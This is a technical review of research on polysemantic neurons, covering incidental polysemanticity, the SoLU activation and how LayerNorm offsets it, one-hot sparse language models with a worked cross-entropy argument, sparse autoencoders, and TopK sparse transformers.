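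Interference explains the decline. With 128 features present, the typical false reading is about 0.8, almost as large as the strongest possible true one. A threshold high enough to block it would also block most of the real feature. Jermyn and colleagues make a similar argument from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Exact recovery of 512 features from 64 numbers becomes impossible as the number of features present approaches 64, so it isn't surprising that training finds a different algorithm.

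This reverses the pattern in Elhage and colleagues' networks, where rarer features made neurons more polysemantic. Those networks had too few neurons for every feature, and sharing a neuron did less harm when features were rare. With enough neurons, the network is limited by how well it can tell features apart in the compressed input, which is easier when few are present. Very rare features did reduce the number of monosemantic neurons in these networks too, but this was apparently a training problem. The features appeared so seldom that the biases had decayed before the network learned them. Slower decay recovered many of the lost neurons.

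### Two features on one neuron by chance

A network can represent two features with the same neuron even when it has enough neurons for every feature and training pushes its activations to be sparse. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) found in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that random starting weights can assign two unrelated features to the same neuron and that training can then strengthen the overlap. They call this incidental polysemanticity because the network didn't need the features to share a neuron to achieve a low loss.

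The team's preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, demonstrates the effect in a network similar to Elhage and colleagues' original one. The network has n features and m ≥ n hidden units, and it outputs ReLU(WWᵀx), without biases. Each input contains exactly one feature, and training applies an L1 penalty to the hidden activations. The hidden layer has no ReLU, but the L1 penalty gives it a privileged basis, so its units can loosely be called neurons.

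At first, each feature has small random weights to all m neurons. Training pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, to bring the feature's vector to full length, while L1 pushes every weight down by the same amount. A weight therefore grows if it is larger than the sum of the squared weights divided by the sum of their absolute values, and shrinks if it is smaller. This threshold is a kind of average, so as long as the weights are unequal, some are above it and some below. For example, if a feature has weights of 0.8 and 0.6 on two neurons, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. The first weight grows and the second shrinks until the feature has a single neuron. By default, this is the neuron that had the largest weight at the start.

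Two features may start with their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, each feature causes a false reading of the other, and training soon drives at least one of them to zero. If the weights have opposite signs, the false reading is negative and the output ReLU removes it, so training doesn't move the features to separate neurons and the neuron ends up representing both. The report calls this a benign collision.

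### Counting the collisions

Any one of the m neurons is equally likely to have a feature's largest starting weight. The probability that two given features have the same one is therefore 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

n(n − 1)/2m

With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, there are 32,640 pairs of features and about 8 expected collisions. About half of the collisions should involve opposite signs, which leaves about 4 polysemantic neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity* approximates this number as n²/4m, where n is the number of features and m is the number of neurons. In experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, the number of polysemantic neurons followed this formula, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate.

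Getting rid of every collision would take a very large number of neurons. A network with 256 features would need 32,640 neurons, about 128 per feature, to bring the expected number of colliding pairs down to one. With a million features, it would need about 500 billion. But the share of features affected becomes small well before that point. At 4,096 neurons, the four polysemantic neurons involve only about 8 of the 256 features, or 3%. If a few shared neurons are acceptable, the layer still has to be wide, but it needs far fewer than n² neurons for n features.

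### How both results can hold

For Jermyn and colleagues' 512 features and 1,024 neurons, the same formula predicts about 128 colliding pairs and 64 polysemantic neurons that represent two features each, so a quarter of all features would share a neuron. But in their best run, 508 features had a strictly monosemantic neuron and the other four came close.

The two networks differ in whether sharing a neuron between features causes errors. Jermyn and colleagues' neurons have a ReLU, so a neuron can't store two features with opposite signs. If a neuron responds to two features, either one alone causes a false output for the other unless other neurons cancel it. Their inputs also contain eight features on average, so any two features sometimes appear together. In the other network, opposite signs let two features share a neuron without error, and the features never appear together.

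This limits how far the collision count applies to language models. Two features can't share a neuron through opposite signs in an MLP layer with ReLU, though they can in a gated one. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that sharing could also be harmless if the two features never appear in the same context and the rest of the network uses the context to tell them apart. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons, like L1, can produce incidental polysemanticity.

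A commenter on the preliminary report objected that the result probably depends on features never appearing together. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, and perhaps disappear, if features appeared independently and often enough. The reply was that most pairs of unrelated features very rarely appear together in practice. The report has no experiment that varies how often features appear together.

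Suppose that two features already share a neuron, with weights 1 and −1, and sometimes appear together. To separate them, training has to build up a weight on an unused neuron, but a tiny weight there increases the L1 penalty more than it reduces the error. Sharing the neuron is therefore a local minimum however often the features appear together, even if separate neurons would give a much lower loss. Features that often appear together could still end up on separate neurons, but they would have to separate early, while both still have weights on several neurons.

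L1 thus gives each feature a single neuron in this network, but it can also preserve an accidental overlap. Which features overlap depends on the starting weights and the path of training, as the number of monosemantic neurons did in Jermyn and colleagues' runs.

A neuron in a trained model may therefore be polysemantic because the model had too few neurons or because of an accident in training. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether anyone can tell which from the final weights. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adds a third possibility, that the features' directions are perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons.

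If the overlap is an accident, changing the training might undo it without a wider layer. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes duplicating a polysemantic neuron, reducing the outgoing weights so that the layer's output stays the same, adding a little noise to each copy's incoming weights and training a bit longer, so that each copy could take over one feature. The paper doesn't test this. If each feature simply moved to the copy on which its weight happened to be larger, the two features would separate about half the time, and the neurons that remained polysemantic would need another attempt.

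## SoLU, an activation function that makes neurons compete

Besides adding an L1 penalty or starting with negative biases, researchers can change the activation function σ itself. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested a function called SoLU in language models with up to 50 billion parameters. SoLU made more neurons appear to have a clear meaning, but the team also found signs that it had made other features harder to see.

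### How the competition works

Many language models use GELU, which is close to x·sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that acts as a gate. It is near 1 when the neuron's input is strongly positive and near 0 when it is strongly negative. Each neuron's gate depends only on its own input. SoLU, short for softmax linear unit, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

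softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in the layer, W₁h + b₁. The gates are positive and add up to 1, so a larger gate for one neuron means smaller gates for the others.

In a layer of four neurons, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), because the first neuron gets 95% of the softmax. The inputs (1, 1, 1, 1) become (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), because each neuron gets a quarter. The inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), so the large inputs are roughly halved and the small ones almost disappear.

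This should favor features represented by single neurons. The input vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but SoLU turns the first into a vector of length 3.8 and the second into one of length 1. A feature spread evenly over four neurons therefore has about a quarter of the effect on the layer's output. Larger outgoing weights can't fully correct for this, because the weights are fixed and the loss depends on which other features are present. For example, a feature that gives two of the four neurons an input of 1 activates each of them at 0.37 when it appears alone, but at 0.25 when another feature gives the other two an input of 1.

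SoLU produces a soft form of sparsity because it shrinks activations without setting them to zero. It limits the total activation, whereas the hard limits in later models restrict the number of active neurons. Since the gates add up to 1, the sum of the activations is a weighted average of the inputs and can't exceed the largest one. Ten neurons with inputs of 5 would produce a total activation of 50 with ReLU, but at most 5 with SoLU.

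A neuron needs a larger input to dominate the softmax in a real layer than in the four-neuron examples, because it competes with many more neurons. The SoLU model studied in *Neuron to Graph* (2023) has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. If all the others had inputs of zero, a neuron with an input of 4 would get under 2% of the softmax and have an activation of 0.07. It would need an input of about 8 to get half of the softmax, and an input of 12 would give it 98%.

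### How LayerNorm restores small activations

In preliminary experiments, SoLU on its own seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. Elhage and colleagues then added layer normalization (LayerNorm) immediately after SoLU, hoping to fix problems with the scale of the activations and make training easier. With this change, the performance penalty disappeared.

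LayerNorm takes a list of numbers, subtracts their average from each, and divides the results by the list's standard deviation. It then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry, which the example below leaves out. Dividing every number in the list by ten also divides the standard deviation by ten, so the output stays the same. LayerNorm therefore reverses any suppression that affects the whole list equally.

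Suppose feature A gives neuron 1 an input of 4, and feature B gives neurons 1 and 2 an input of 1 each. Neuron 1 then responds to both features.

| Features present | Inputs | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| B only | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| A and B | (5, 1, 0, 0) | (4.85, 0.02, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58) |

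After SoLU, neuron 1 is ten times as active for A as for B, so anyone who collected its strongest examples there would see only A. But the rest of the model receives the numbers in the last column, where neuron 1 has a value of 1.73 for A and 1 for B. SoLU made the vector for B seven times shorter than the vector for A, and LayerNorm made their lengths equal again.

B's signal is weakened only when A is also present. Neuron 2's value then differs from those of the two silent neurons by about 0.01, compared with 2 when B is alone. As in the toy networks, this does little harm if the two features rarely appear together.

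Elhage and colleagues show that the loophole is built into the arithmetic. The softmax divides every activation in the layer by the same sum, and LayerNorm cancels that division:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

A model that used x·exp(x) followed by LayerNorm would therefore behave identically. Neurons still compete to some extent, because the exponential enlarges the differences between them. An input of 4 gives 218 and an input of 1 gives 2.7, and LayerNorm then divides both by a standard deviation that depends mostly on the larger one. So the model still benefits from giving separate neurons to features it must detect at the same time. But the softmax's denominator affects only the activations before LayerNorm, which is where the team measured them.

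### The blinded ratings

With LayerNorm, the SoLU models performed about as well as ordinary ones. Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of models with between 10 million and 50 billion parameters, and each SoLU model performed as well as expected of an ordinary model within 5% of its size. Results on seven sets of test questions were also similar overall, though the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The SoLU models trained less than 1% more slowly.

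At each of five model sizes, the team picked 60 random neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model. Three of the paper's authors rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, a rater spent one or two minutes looking at about 20 passages in which it fired strongly, with the activations highlighted. The rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

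| Layers in the model | Interpretable neurons, ordinary model | Interpretable neurons, SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 16, 24 and 40 | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 (50 billion parameters) | 33% | 42% |

The gain in the four smaller sizes is too large to be an accident of sampling. Together they include 240 neurons of each kind, and the gap of 25 percentage points is nearly six standard errors. At 64 layers, the gap is about five neurons out of 60, which chance could easily produce, so the ratings don't establish that SoLU helped in the largest model. They also don't establish that the benefit shrank, since the difference between the two gains is less than two standard errors.

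Elhage and colleagues don't know why the largest model did worse. They suggest that its neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are hard to recognize in two minutes. That explanation would be more convincing if the ordinary model's neurons had also become harder to interpret, but the share of its neurons that were interpretable hardly changed. Alternatively, something about very deep models may weaken SoLU's effect. The larger models also split each layer's neurons into blocks, and neurons competed only within their own block, but this seemed to make little difference in informal experiments.

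The team also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. The share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models. LayerNorm may have caused part of the gain, but with only 60 neurons rated, this share is hard to distinguish from either of the other two.

One rater judged about 20% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable, a larger difference than the other two raters found. They put the ordinary neurons at about 40%. When the team discussed the results, this rater seemed to have been less willing to ignore small activations. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a stricter definition of interpretable might therefore make SoLU look even better. But SoLU shrinks small activations before anyone measures them, so a rater who objects to them would prefer SoLU neurons even if their other meanings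 had only become fainter.

### Features that became harder to see

Elhage and colleagues think SoLU creates something like two tiers of features. Some line up with individual neurons and dominate the layer's activations whenever they are present. Others are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no neuron-aligned feature is present, because LayerNorm then scales them up. They suspect that many of these spread-out features are essential to the model's performance and harder to study than in an ordinary model.

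Part of Elhage and colleagues' evidence is that performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out activity and recovered when LayerNorm could restore it, as one would expect if the model needed superposition. They call this evidence circumstantial. They added LayerNorm to make the models easier to train, which may also have improved performance, so they claim only that superposition explains at least part of the recovery.

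Comparing neurons before and after LayerNorm, across a range of activation levels, gave more direct evidence. Neurons that had seemed interpretable responded to many more unrelated examples after LayerNorm, especially among their weak activations. For a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", mainly in descriptions of body parts, one of the researchers checked whether about a thousand examples fitted that description. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated after LayerNorm than before. He knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which from after, and the team warns that this could have biased the result, though they thought the effect too striking to be an illusion.

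Finding unrelated examples among a neuron's weak activations doesn't show how much the model uses those activations. Because LayerNorm subtracts the layer's average, a neuron's value afterwards also depends on the other neurons, which could produce some weak activations with no meaning. To find out whether a suppressed feature matters, researchers would have to remove it and measure the effect on the model's predictions.

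### What the ratings support

In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU increased the share of neurons whose strongest activations have a recognizable theme. The ratings don't establish that it makes neurons monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues later added a warning that they had become more pessimistic about this measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activation would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt it, especially for methods that push the strongest activations to look clean. They now consider the measure a poor guide for designing monosemantic models.

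SoLU also has the problem that it changes the measure of interpretability itself. A model that used x·exp(x) instead would behave identically, and its neurons would have the same effect on every token. But their activations before LayerNorm would be different, so different examples could rank highest, and raters might judge a different share of neurons interpretable. Ranking by SoLU's activations favors tokens on which a neuron dominates its layer, where the neuron's meaning is probably clearest.

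The raters also didn't see text that fit a supposed pattern but didn't activate the neuron, unless it happened to be in the same passage as text that did. They could therefore conclude that a neuron responded to music when it responded only to some kinds of music.

The evidence for a single meaning is stronger for some individual neurons. In a one-layer model, a neuron affects only the prediction of the next token, so its outgoing weights provide a second check on its meaning. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron in their one-layer SoLU model that appeared to fire only on base64 text. Its weights made the mixed-case fragments found in base64 more likely and common English words less likely. Neuron 470 in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer ReLU model responds to base64 and several other kinds of text. The two models differ in more than their activation functions, so this contrast is only suggestive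 evidence that SoLU made the difference.

SoLU also helped the team to study parts of larger models where they had made almost no progress before. In early layers, they found three neurons for the word "die", one each for its use in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In a middle layer, one neuron seemed to respond to numbers only when they counted people. A neuron in a final layer fired on the token "st" and made "rag" more likely to follow, as in "stragglers". These discoveries are useful even if the neurons also have other, weaker meanings, but researchers who find many such neurons may wrongly think that they have found all the layer's features. One commenter on *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, argued that a model that only seems interpretable is more dangerous than one that plainly isn't. The summary also raised the question of which features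 get their own neurons. If they are the most important ones, the hidden remainder matters less, but the ratings don't show whether they are.

### Later tests of SoLU models

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the SoLU paper, made these results easier for others to check by training and releasing pairs of small models with one to four layers. The models in each pair had the same starting weights and order of training data, but one used SoLU and the other used GELU. In *200 COP in MI*, part of a list of open problems in interpretability, he suggested repeating the ratings on these models, finding a better measure of polysemanticity and testing whether LayerNorm restores suppressed features.

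Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, investigated the last suggestion in the one-layer SoLU model. They looked for neurons that were weakly active before LayerNorm but whose removal after LayerNorm had a large effect on the loss, and found no distinct group of them. They also looked for tokens on which the layer had a large effect although no neuron stood out. LayerNorm didn't amplify the activations on those tokens any more than on random ones.

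This is weak evidence against the loophole. The team did the work at a hackathon, used a small set of prompts and warned that they had not checked the results carefully. Their first test also seems to compare neurons one at a time. If a feature is spread over a hundred neurons, removing any one of them would barely change the loss, so the test could miss the features it was meant to find. Bagiński and colleagues say the question remains unresolved and that their experiments may contain evidence they didn't recognize.

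A different kind of test suggests that SoLU models may represent less than GELU models. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the early layers of one of Nanda's models to the later layers of another, training only a linear map between the two residual streams. In both the three-layer and four-layer models, the loss was higher when SoLU layers fed into GELU layers than when GELU layers fed into SoLU layers, at every join they tested.

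Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers. Difficulty in fitting the linear map probably doesn't explain the result, because a SoLU model was easier to join to a copy of itself than a GELU model was. If the conjecture is right, LayerNorm doesn't restore everything SoLU suppresses, and some features are missing rather than hidden. But the test compares residual streams, not neurons, and a linear map can't recover information stored in a more complicated form. The models were tiny, with 9.4 and 13 million parameters, and Brown and colleagues don't know whether the difference would persist in much larger ones.

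A toy experiment with SoLU gave a seemingly opposite result, but it doesn't test Elhage and colleagues' proposal to make hidden neurons compete. *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* compared six activation functions in networks that compress 200 features into 20 dimensions, and SoLU packed nearly 20 features into each dimension when features were sparse. Those networks apply the activation function to the reconstructed features at the output, so the features compete there and the hidden dimensions don't compete at all. Since several features can be present at once, a function that favors one of them is poorly suited to reconstructing them all. The networks also had no LayerNorm.

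Other researchers have used SoLU models without retesting the earlier finding that these models have more neurons with a single meaning. *Neuron to Graph* cites that finding as its reason for using a six-layer SoLU model to try out a method for automatically describing what makes a neuron fire. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) counts the reliance on SoLU models as a limitation of this kind of work, since such models remain uncommon.

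## Language models in which only one neuron fires at a time

SoLU makes neurons compete but lets any number of them stay active. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic also trained language models with much sparser activity. In the extreme case the activations were one-hot, meaning exactly one neuron in the layer was active on each token. Superposition is impossible in such a layer, but the team found that individual neurons could still be polysemantic. They concluded that no change of architecture would make a language model fully monosemantic, and supported this with a short calculation.

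### What Anthropic reported

Elhage and colleagues had proposed three strategies: training models without superposition, extracting features from an ordinary model after training, and combining the two. Bricken and colleagues at first expected monosemantic models to have a much higher loss. They were willing to accept that, because even a poor model would be useful for research if they could interpret its neurons one at a time. They abandoned the first strategy because the sparse models' neurons weren't cleanly interpretable. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, therefore misreports the result in attributing the failure to "unmanageable loss".

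When only one neuron fires at a time, features can't share neurons in different combinations, which rules out superposition. The layer's output depends only on which neuron fired and how strongly.

The October 2023 article contains no data on these runs. It omits the models' size, loss and number of neurons, the method that made their activations sparse, and any example of a polysemantic neuron. Its statement of contributions credits Brian Chen with the experiments and says that neurons in his models "typically activated in isolation", so more than one neuron may sometimes have fired at once. The article also doesn't explain how the team judged these neurons, which matters because researchers use several tests of monosemanticity. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* notes that a unit can pass one test, such as firing on a coherent set of inputs, and fail another, such as having a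 single causal role.

Readers therefore can't tell whether most or only some of the neurons were polysemantic, or whether a wider layer would have had fewer polysemantic neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a later essay on LessWrong, lists several ways in which neurons could be polysemantic without superposition but acknowledges that it has no concrete demonstration in a real model. In Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, monosemantic and polysemantic solutions had the same loss. Bricken and colleagues say that later work on more realistic tasks suggested this was specific to the toy task, but they don't describe that work, which makes this claim harder to check than their calculation.

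### One neuron and four features

The calculation uses a model that predicts the next token from four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, all four are equally common, and each is always followed by its own token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, so it can distinguish only two situations, and it outputs the best probabilities it can for each.

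Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct next token. The loss is zero if the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, and ln 3, or about 1.10, if it gives it a probability of 1/3.

Suppose the neuron fires only on A. When it is on, the model predicts A's token with certainty. When it is off, the model gives each of the other three tokens a probability of 1/3. The average loss is

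¼ · 0 + ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has two equally likely tokens to choose between, so the loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

With no neuron, the loss would be ln 4, or about 1.39. The polysemantic neuron never shows with certainty which feature is present, but it gives a lower loss than the monosemantic one, which leaves the model unable to distinguish B, C and D.

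### Why the loss depends on how often the neuron fires

Bricken and colleagues work out only these two cases, but a general formula follows from the same assumptions. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy H is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. If each feature determines the next token and also determines whether the neuron fires, the lowest possible loss is

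loss = H(feature) − H(neuron's state)

The data fix the entropy of the features, so training can lower the loss only by raising the entropy of the neuron's state. For a neuron that fires on a share q of tokens, that entropy is

H(neuron's state) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

It is zero when the neuron never fires and reaches its maximum, ln 2, when the neuron fires half the time. In the four-feature example, firing on A alone subtracts 0.56 from 1.39, and firing on A and B subtracts 0.69, which gives the two losses above.

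The loss is exactly the same whether the neuron pairs A with B, C or D, because the formula doesn't include what the neuron responds to. If A is Korean text, B is Japanese text and C is an academic citation, a neuron for Korean and citations does as well as a neuron for Korean and Japanese. In this example, cross-entropy is lower when a neuron fires close to half the time, whether or not the inputs it fires on have anything in common.

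### When there are enough neurons

The result changes as the layer gets wider. Suppose there are eight equally common, mutually exclusive features and several on/off neurons, at most one of which fires at a time. The layer then has one more state than it has neurons, because all the neurons can be off. The losses below are calculated from the formula, not measured in experiments.

| Neurons | Loss if each neuron has one feature | Lowest loss if neurons can share features |
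|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

If two neurons are each dedicated to one feature, the other six features activate no neuron, and the loss is ¾ · ln 6. Dividing the features into groups of three, three and two across the three available states (either neuron firing, or neither) lowers the loss by about a quarter. With six neurons, two features still have to share a state, but the loss is the same whether they activate the same neuron or none. With seven, every feature can have its own state, which makes the loss zero. Putting two features on the same neuron would then raise the loss by 0.17, so cross-entropy is lowest when the neurons are monosemantic.

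A strict one-hot layer always has one neuron firing, so it can't represent a feature by leaving every neuron off, and eight features need eight neurons. With fewer neurons, at least one must be polysemantic, whatever loss the model trains on. If the one-hot models had more features to represent than neurons, the one-hot constraint would have guaranteed some of the polysemanticity that the team found.

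When features differ in frequency, the rare ones are more likely to share a state, because the entropy of the layer's state is highest when all states are equally common. Suppose two features each appear on 25% of tokens, ten others appear on 5% each, and the layer has four states. The loss is lowest, at 0.80, when each common feature has its own state and the ten rare ones are split into two groups of five, with one state per group. Giving one rare feature its own state and grouping the other nine would raise the loss to 0.99.

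If features in text were mutually exclusive, each neuron in a one-hot layer of 512 would ideally fire on about 0.2% of tokens. Arabic script accounts for only 0.13% of tokens, so it would probably share a neuron with something else. With 8,192 neurons, the ideal rate is 0.012%, and Arabic script could have about ten neurons, each with a narrower meaning. Something like this happened when Bricken and colleagues gave their sparse autoencoders more units. The autoencoder with 512 units had a single unit for base64, while the one with 4,096 had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text.

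### Rare firing with several meanings

The formula gives little reason to expect that limiting how often a neuron fires will stop it from acquiring several meanings. Suppose a neuron may fire on at most 10% of tokens, and the data include one feature that appears on 10% of tokens and two that appear on 5% each. Firing on the common feature lowers the loss by 0.33, and so does firing on both of the rarer ones, so the cap doesn't favour a neuron with one meaning.

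If no feature is more common than 5%, sharing a neuron between features still lowers the loss more, even with the cap. A neuron that fires on two such features lowers the loss by 0.33, compared with 0.20 for a neuron that fires on one.

A fixed penalty for each firing has a similar effect. If every firing adds c to the loss, the best firing rate is 1/(1 + eᶜ). A penalty of 4.6 makes that rate 1%, and if every feature appears on 0.2% of tokens, the best neuron responds to five features. With the same penalty, it would respond to more features if each were rarer.

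### Why squared error can give a different result

Elhage and colleagues trained their toy networks with squared error instead of cross-entropy. To compare the two losses on the four-feature example, suppose the model outputs one number per token, with a target of 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. If k features are equally likely in some state, the best output is 1/k for each of their tokens, and the squared errors add up to 1 − 1/k.

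When the neuron fires only on A, the error is zero a quarter of the time and 2/3 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. When it fires on A and B, the error is always 0.5, so the monosemantic and polysemantic neurons have the same average error. With any number of equally common features, the error depends only on how many states the layer has, not on how it divides the features among them. For example, eight features and two neurons give an error of 0.625 whether each neuron fires on one feature or several.

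The difference comes from how the two losses penalize a model for ignoring features. If a model fails to distinguish k features, its cross-entropy loss is ln k, which keeps growing with k, from 2.3 for ten features to 6.9 for a thousand. Its squared error rises only from 0.9 to 0.999, so leaving many features undistinguished adds hardly any more loss than leaving a few.

If the features differ in importance, a monosemantic neuron can have a lower squared error than one that fires on several features. For example, if errors on A's output count four times as much as errors on the others, a neuron that fires only on A has a loss of 0.5, while one that fires on A and B has a loss of 0.875. The monosemantic neuron can also have the lower error under the 10% cap. If the remaining 80% of tokens are spread over a great many very rare features, firing on the single 10% feature lowers the squared error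 about twice as much as firing on the two 5% features.

Squared error doesn't guarantee one meaning per neuron. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* analyses a network that is trained on squared error and can use superposition. The most important features get a full dimension each, the least important get none, and those in between share dimensions. How many share depends on kurtosis, a measure of how much a feature's values are dominated by rare extremes, which rises as features become sparser. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, no features share. At 9, features share if their importance is between a quarter and all of what a full dimension requires.

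### From sparse models to sparse autoencoders

Anthropic had moved towards extracting features from ordinary models before it published the argument about cross-entropy. Its *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) described the team's ad hoc experiments on superposition in real models as sometimes interesting but inconclusive, and said the team was now concentrating on dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.

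In their October article, Bricken and colleagues explain why sparsity might work better in an autoencoder than in the language model. A language model trains on cross-entropy because it predicts tokens, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs activations, which are numbers, so it can train on squared error with an L1 penalty. They argue that with this loss, sparsity can keep superposition out of the autoencoder's dictionary.

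The autoencoder also avoids a shortage of units, which may matter as much as the choice of loss. It can have more units than the model has neurons, and several units can be active at once. The team trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 units on the same 512 neurons, without changing the model or making it perform worse.

But the autoencoder only approximates the layer's activations. When Bricken and colleagues replaced them with the output of their 4,096-unit autoencoder, the layer kept 79% of its contribution to lowering the model's loss. An autoencoder with 131,072 units kept 94.5%.

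*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found less overlap between concepts in autoencoders than in neurons, though the overlap was still substantial. It identified the units with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. About 38% of these units were common to all four in the original model, compared with about 18% in an autoencoder with roughly 16,000 units. This is an imperfect measure of polysemanticity, because a unit that responds only to medical text could be active on nouns, verbs and adjectives.

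### Whether the approach is "fundamentally non-viable"

Bricken and colleagues call the attempt to train monosemantic models "fundamentally non-viable". Their calculation supports this for layers with fewer states than features. Such a layer can represent many features ambiguously or a few clearly, and representing many ambiguously gives a lower cross-entropy loss. This trade-off doesn't arise in a layer that has a state for every feature.

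The shortage of neurons is probably severe in small models. In the 4,096-unit autoencoder, about 3,600 units fired on more than one token in a million, and larger autoencoters learned still rarer features. If each of those 3,600 units stands for a separate feature, each neuron in a one-hot layer of 512 would have to represent about seven features. This could explain the negative result, but the article doesn't give the width of the one-hot models, so readers can't check.

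A one-hot layer also needs many more neurons than a layer that lets several fire together, because features in real text can appear together. Ten independent yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations. A one-hot layer needs a separate neuron for each combination, so every feature is spread over half of the neurons. If ten neurons can fire together, ten are enough, one for each feature. A one-hot model's failure is therefore weak evidence that models with a few active neurons would also fail.

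The four-feature example is also unusually favourable to unrelated pairings, because every feature predicts a different token. If A and B predicted the same token, a neuron that fires on A and B would give a loss of 0.35, compared with 0.69 for one that fires on A and C. Cross-entropy therefore favours grouping features that are followed by similar tokens. Such a neuron might look polysemantic to someone who examines only its inputs, although it has a single effect on the prediction. That seems unlikely to explain a neuron that responds to Korean and citations, which are usually followed by quite different tokens.

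However, as *Incidental polysemanticity* suggested, pairing unrelated features in one neuron can be harmless if the rest of the model uses context to distinguish them. For example, the current token influences the prediction through the residual stream without passing through the MLP layer, so giving Korean text and citations separate neurons may not improve a model's predictions, even when it has neurons to spare.

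The case for width is even weaker when neurons can vary in strength. The example assumes that a neuron is either on or off, but a ReLU neuron can be weakly or strongly active. Suppose that one neuron has an activation of 0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 3 for D. It adds 0, 10, 20 and 30 times its activation to the scores of the four tokens, which start at 0, −5, −20 and −45. When C is present, the scores are 0, 15, 20 and 15, and the final softmax gives C's token 99% of the probability. The average loss over the four features is about 0.01, so adding more neurons could hardly improve the prediction, even though this neuron is polysemantic. This would not work if the active neuron always had to output exactly 1, but a limit on the number of active neurons doesn't impose that.

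Something related may happen in trained models. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that forcing a one-layer transformer to have sparse activations can lead it to use non-linear representations, in which features don't correspond simply to directions. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results in these updates as preliminary.

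A wide layer can have monosemantic neurons and still reach a low loss, but training won't necessarily produce them, and features can still end up on the same neuron by accident. Korznikov and colleagues later had much better results with wide layers, but they always allowed at least eight active neurons, so they didn't test whether a wide enough one-hot layer could also succeed.

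## Language models limited to a few active neurons per token

Bricken and colleagues abandoned models with one active neuron per token. Korznikov and colleagues allow at least eight, and their main model has very wide MLP layers. Its neurons are much easier to describe than those of an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. However, their model is tiny and was trained on children's stories, and their test can't rule out that some neurons have several meanings.

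### How the Sparse Transformer works

The Sparse Transformer has five layers, eight attention heads and a residual stream of 256 numbers. Its training text is TinyStories, a collection of short stories that GPT-4 wrote in simple language. It differs from an ordinary transformer mainly in its MLP layers:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

The rows of V_in are the neurons' keys, and the columns of V_out are their values. With K = 2, for example, activations of (5, 3, 2, 0) become (5, 3, 0, 0).

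The third neuron now has no effect on the rest of the model, whereas in a SoLU model LayerNorm could have enlarged its activation again. TopK still keeps some weak activations because the threshold changes from token to token. An activation of 2 is kept on any token where fewer than K neurons have larger activations.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models, one for each combination of seven widths and five sparsity settings. The widths range from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer, which is 1 to 64 times the size of the residual stream. Four of the sparsity settings limit the number of active neurons per token (K) to 8, 16, 32 or 64, and the fifth sets no limit, which makes the model dense. They trained every model on about 4.9 billion tokens in the same order and with the same random seed.

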